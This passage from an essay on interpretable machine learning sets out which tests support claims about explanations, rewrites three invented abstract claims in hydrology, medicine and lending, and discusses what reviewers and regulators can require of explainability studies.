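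| Familiar inputs | Specialists can check the inputs for errors and leaks | A definition of each input and when it becomes available; a review by specialists outside the team | The specialists can't tell what an input measures, or miss a leak that the researchers planted | Definitions: Collins and colleagues. Outside review and planted leak: inferred |
| Small enough to read | The intended readers can work out what the model will predict | The full model; a test in which readers predict its output for new cases | Readers do no better than people who see only the inputs | Full model: Collins and colleagues. Reader test: Doshi-Velez and Kim |
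| Contribution scores | Compared with stated reference cases, these inputs moved this model's prediction by these amounts | The method's version, reference cases and output; rankings from about 25 retrained models; the effect of changing the top inputs and of changing random ones | Random inputs matter as much; for a claim about ranking, the order reverses after retraining | Settings: Tejani and colleagues. Retraining: Brankovic and colleagues. Requiring the random comparison: inferred |
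| Highlighted evidence or written reasons | The output depends on what the model highlighted or cited | A rerun without that evidence, and another without a similar amount of other evidence | The output barely changes, or changes as much in the comparison | A faithfulness test: Moshkovitz and colleagues. This version of it: inferred |
| Structure from domain theory | The part named "soil" behaves like soil | A comparison with a nonsensical structure, using measurements left out of training; a check that the part affects the output | The nonsensical structure does as well, or the model bypasses the part | Inferred from the bucket studies |
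| Decoded internal states | The quantity is readable from the network, or changing the state changes the output | For "readable", a probe compared with the raw inputs and an untrained network; for "changes", an intervention compared with random changes of the same size | The comparison does as well, or the output doesn't respond as predicted | Matching claim to evidence: Joshi and colleagues. Requiring both comparisons: inferred |

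All six claims are about the model. An author who also makes claims about rivers, patients or borrowers needs evidence from outside the model, such as new measurements or an experiment.

Even the first row can reveal serious mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues describe a sepsis model that the company Epic released to hospitals across the United States. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics, which doctors typically do after diagnosing sepsis. So the model looked better in testing than it could be in use, and a doctor who read the list of inputs could have seen why.

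Some results that seem to refute an explanation need careful reading. If an X-ray shows two clear signs of pneumonia, covering either one may leave the prediction unchanged because the other is enough. The researcher should cover both before concluding that the heatmap is wrong. If a SHAP ranking reverses after retraining, it no longer supports a general statement about which input matters more, but each ranking may still be accurate for its own model.

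The comparisons in the last row are necessary because a decoded state can look meaningful by chance. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic descriptions of a network's features can get high scores even when the structure is random.

Authors should also decide what would count as failure before they run the test. Tejani and colleagues ask researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, to discourage them from searching the data for a result. Extending this request to explanations is an inference, but researchers who can choose among several attribution methods face the same temptation.

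### Three sentences rewritten

The following abstract sentences are invented, as are the results behind them. The hydrology example combines several common claims:

> "Our interpretable LSTM captures the mechanisms of runoff, and its internal states encode soil moisture."

The sentence leaves out who can interpret the network, whether the mechanisms are the network's or the river's, and which meaning of "encode" the authors intend. Suppose the researchers fitted a probe to the memory of one LSTM and got a correlation of 0.88 with soil moisture, while a similar probe got 0.80 from recent weather alone. They didn't change anything inside the network. They could write:

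> "A probe estimated soil moisture from our LSTM's memory with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.80 from recent weather alone. We did not test whether the LSTM uses this information to predict flow."

For medicine, Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, provide a real example of the usual wording. They studied emergency patients at 11 Spanish hospitals, and their abstract promises "interpretable, actionable insights" into who is at risk of high or low blood sugar. One pattern in patients under 87 links high blood sugar to a temperature above 36 °C, kidney disease and a platelet count below 200,000 per microlitre. It is hard to see what a doctor should do with this, since most healthy people are warmer than 36 °C. The researchers also replaced missing values with −1, so a rule about low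 platelet counts could pick up patients whose platelets nobody had measured. The effect is probably small, because less than 5% of the values were missing for any input. A simpler, invented version might read:

> "SHAP revealed the drivers of high blood sugar, giving clinicians transparent and actionable insights."

A reader can't tell which version of SHAP the researchers used, which patients served as the reference, or whether the "drivers" raise blood sugar or only the model's estimate. The sentence also doesn't name an action. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of a long hospital stay, which can predict that a patient will get worse but gives the doctor nothing to act on. Suppose kidney function was among the top three inputs in 24 of 25 retrained models, and no clinician used the explanations. The sentence should then be:

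> "Kidney function was among the three largest contributors to estimated risk in 24 of 25 retrained models (interventional SHAP, with all emergency patients as the reference). We did not test its effect on blood sugar, or whether the explanations improve clinicians' decisions."

In lending, the claims are often about fairness and trust:

> "Our explainable credit model ensures fair and trustworthy decisions by giving every rejected applicant clear reasons."

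This doesn't say what the model is trustworthy for, how anyone measured fairness, whether the reasons are faithful or who found them clear. Suppose the researchers took 1,000 rejected applications and changed the four inputs listed as reasons to the average for approved applicants. The model then approved 310 of them, compared with 40 when the researchers changed four random inputs. No applicants took part. The evidence supports a narrower statement:

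> "When we changed the four inputs listed as reasons, the model approved 310 of 1,000 rejected applications, compared with 40 when we changed four random inputs. We did not test whether applicants understood the reasons or whether the model treats groups fairly."

The rewritten versions are longer and less exciting. An author short of space could keep only the first sentence of each, because an abstract doesn't need to disclaim help for clinicians or fair treatment of borrowers if it never claimed them.

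### What reviewers can require

A reviewer has a manuscript, sometimes the code, and limited time, which Kapoor and colleagues say allows little checking. Two editors of a journal issue on predicting children's lives tried to reproduce the results of 12 papers. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, they had succeeded with seven.

Reviewers can't be expected to rerun every explanation, but they can ask the authors for precise wording and for one test that the claim could have failed, along with the code. They can start with the verbs. If a paper says a model "captures", "reveals" or "encodes" something, the reviewer can ask what the authors changed or measured to find out. If the authors don't want to run a test, they can delete the claim, and the paper may still be worth publishing for its predictions. This remedy is an inference, but it takes authors almost no work.

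Reviewers must also be willing to accept papers that report disappointing results, because an author who expects a failed faithfulness test to get the paper rejected has a good reason not to run one. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem and a well-designed evaluation as contributions in themselves. By the same reasoning, a paper on a flood model should be publishable if the model predicts accurately and the paper honestly reports that the model's soil store doesn't behave like soil.

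### What regulators can require

A regulator decides whether a model will be used on people and can check its performance later. These powers justify four demands beyond those a reviewer should make. Each has some support in the checklists or existing law, but the combination and most of the details are inferred.

The developer should provide evidence for the stated use. Collins and colleagues suggest that medical regulators use their checklist to compare the use described in a study with the use for which the manufacturer wants approval. If the manufacturer says that explanations will help doctors catch errors, the evidence should come from doctors who saw some wrong predictions. Showing that explanations increase doctors' trust would not be enough, and explanations don't reliably increase it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a review of ten studies in which explanations increased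 clinicians' trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two.

The developer should also validate the model under changed conditions. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a model can get worse over time as technology, populations and behaviour change. Testing on data from a second hospital covers one such change, and behavioural tests can cover others, as the HydroTuring benchmark does for rivers. A flood agency could require results for a storm larger than any in the record and for a two-year drought. A bank supervisor could ask what happens to a loan model's estimates if every applicant's income falls by 10%. If a model fails some of these tests, the regulator could still allow it, but only for conditions in which it passed.

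Monitoring has to suit how quickly outcomes arrive. Flood forecasters soon see their errors, but lenders wait longer, so they should also watch for early signs of trouble, such as a change in who applies or a rise in the number of decisions staff override. Developers should repeat the behavioural tests and the checks on explanations whenever they retrain a model.

Finally, people need a way to contest decisions. A right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can check the explanation. A lender should keep the applicant's data and the exact version of the model, so that an independent person can correct a mistake, rerun the model and compare the results. Someone must also have the authority to change the decision. People who live along a river can't contest a forecast in this way, but a flood agency could publish its past forecasts and test results so that residents can question its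 choice of model.

### Objections to stricter standards

Human studies are expensive, and for small benefits the cost can be prohibitive. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct judgements in two groups, the number of judgements needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, adding heatmaps to an accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy only from 75.9% to 77.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 12,500 judgements per group, or almost 1,400 clinicians if each judged nine cases. But the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and detecting harm of that size takes only about 270 judgements per group, or 30 clinicians. The required numbers would be somewhat higher in practice, because judgements by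 the same person tend to be alike.

A journal could therefore ask for a small study that would detect serious harm, without expecting proof of a small benefit. It should do so only if the paper makes a claim about people. To save money, Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest showing once that an automatic measure predicts how well people do a particular task, then using that measure in later work on the same task. They intend this to supplement human studies, which would still be needed to establish the measure.

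Small teams may find these demands hard to meet. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the burden but consider it necessary because errors are so widespread, and they let authors and reviewers decide which items apply. Most of the tests in the table need only the team's existing model and data. The main exception is retraining. Training twenty-five versions of a boosted-tree model may take minutes, but a team with a large network might manage only three, in which case it should report three and make a weaker claim.

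Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors do. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The next year, the organizers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Sharing was probably becoming more common anyway, so the checklist may not have caused the whole increase.

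Unsupported claims of following a checklist are a more serious problem. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* reports that, of 118 papers reviewed, only 12 supplied a completed CLAIM checklist, while 70 mentioned following it without any proof. An item-by-item check confirmed an average of 81% of the claims.

A total score can also hide the item that matters. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of models that detect disease around dental implants, the studies met an average of 73.3% of the CLAIM items, but only one reported an explainability method. The others may not have used one, so the average doesn't measure the quality of the explanations. Tejani and colleagues didn't design their checklist as a scoring system. A better form would require a result instead of a yes: "How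 much did the prediction change when you changed the top-ranked input, and how much when you changed a random one?" Authors would have to run the test to answer, unless they made up the result.

The last objection, that evidence of performance is enough, holds for some uses but not all. Kapoor and colleagues make a version of it for commercial prediction, where checking whether predictions come true is often easy and is a better test than a checklist. The argument also holds for everyday river forecasts. It is weaker for loans, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and it can fail in hospitals, where treatment changes the outcome the model was predicting. Tests can also miss rare events. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a ten-year test.

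In these cases, a behavioural test or a trial is often a better addition to the accuracy figures than an explanation. The objection is therefore right that developers can justify using a black box without explaining it, if they have good enough evidence for its intended use. But accuracy doesn't show that people understand the model, so authors with only performance evidence should limit their claims to performance.
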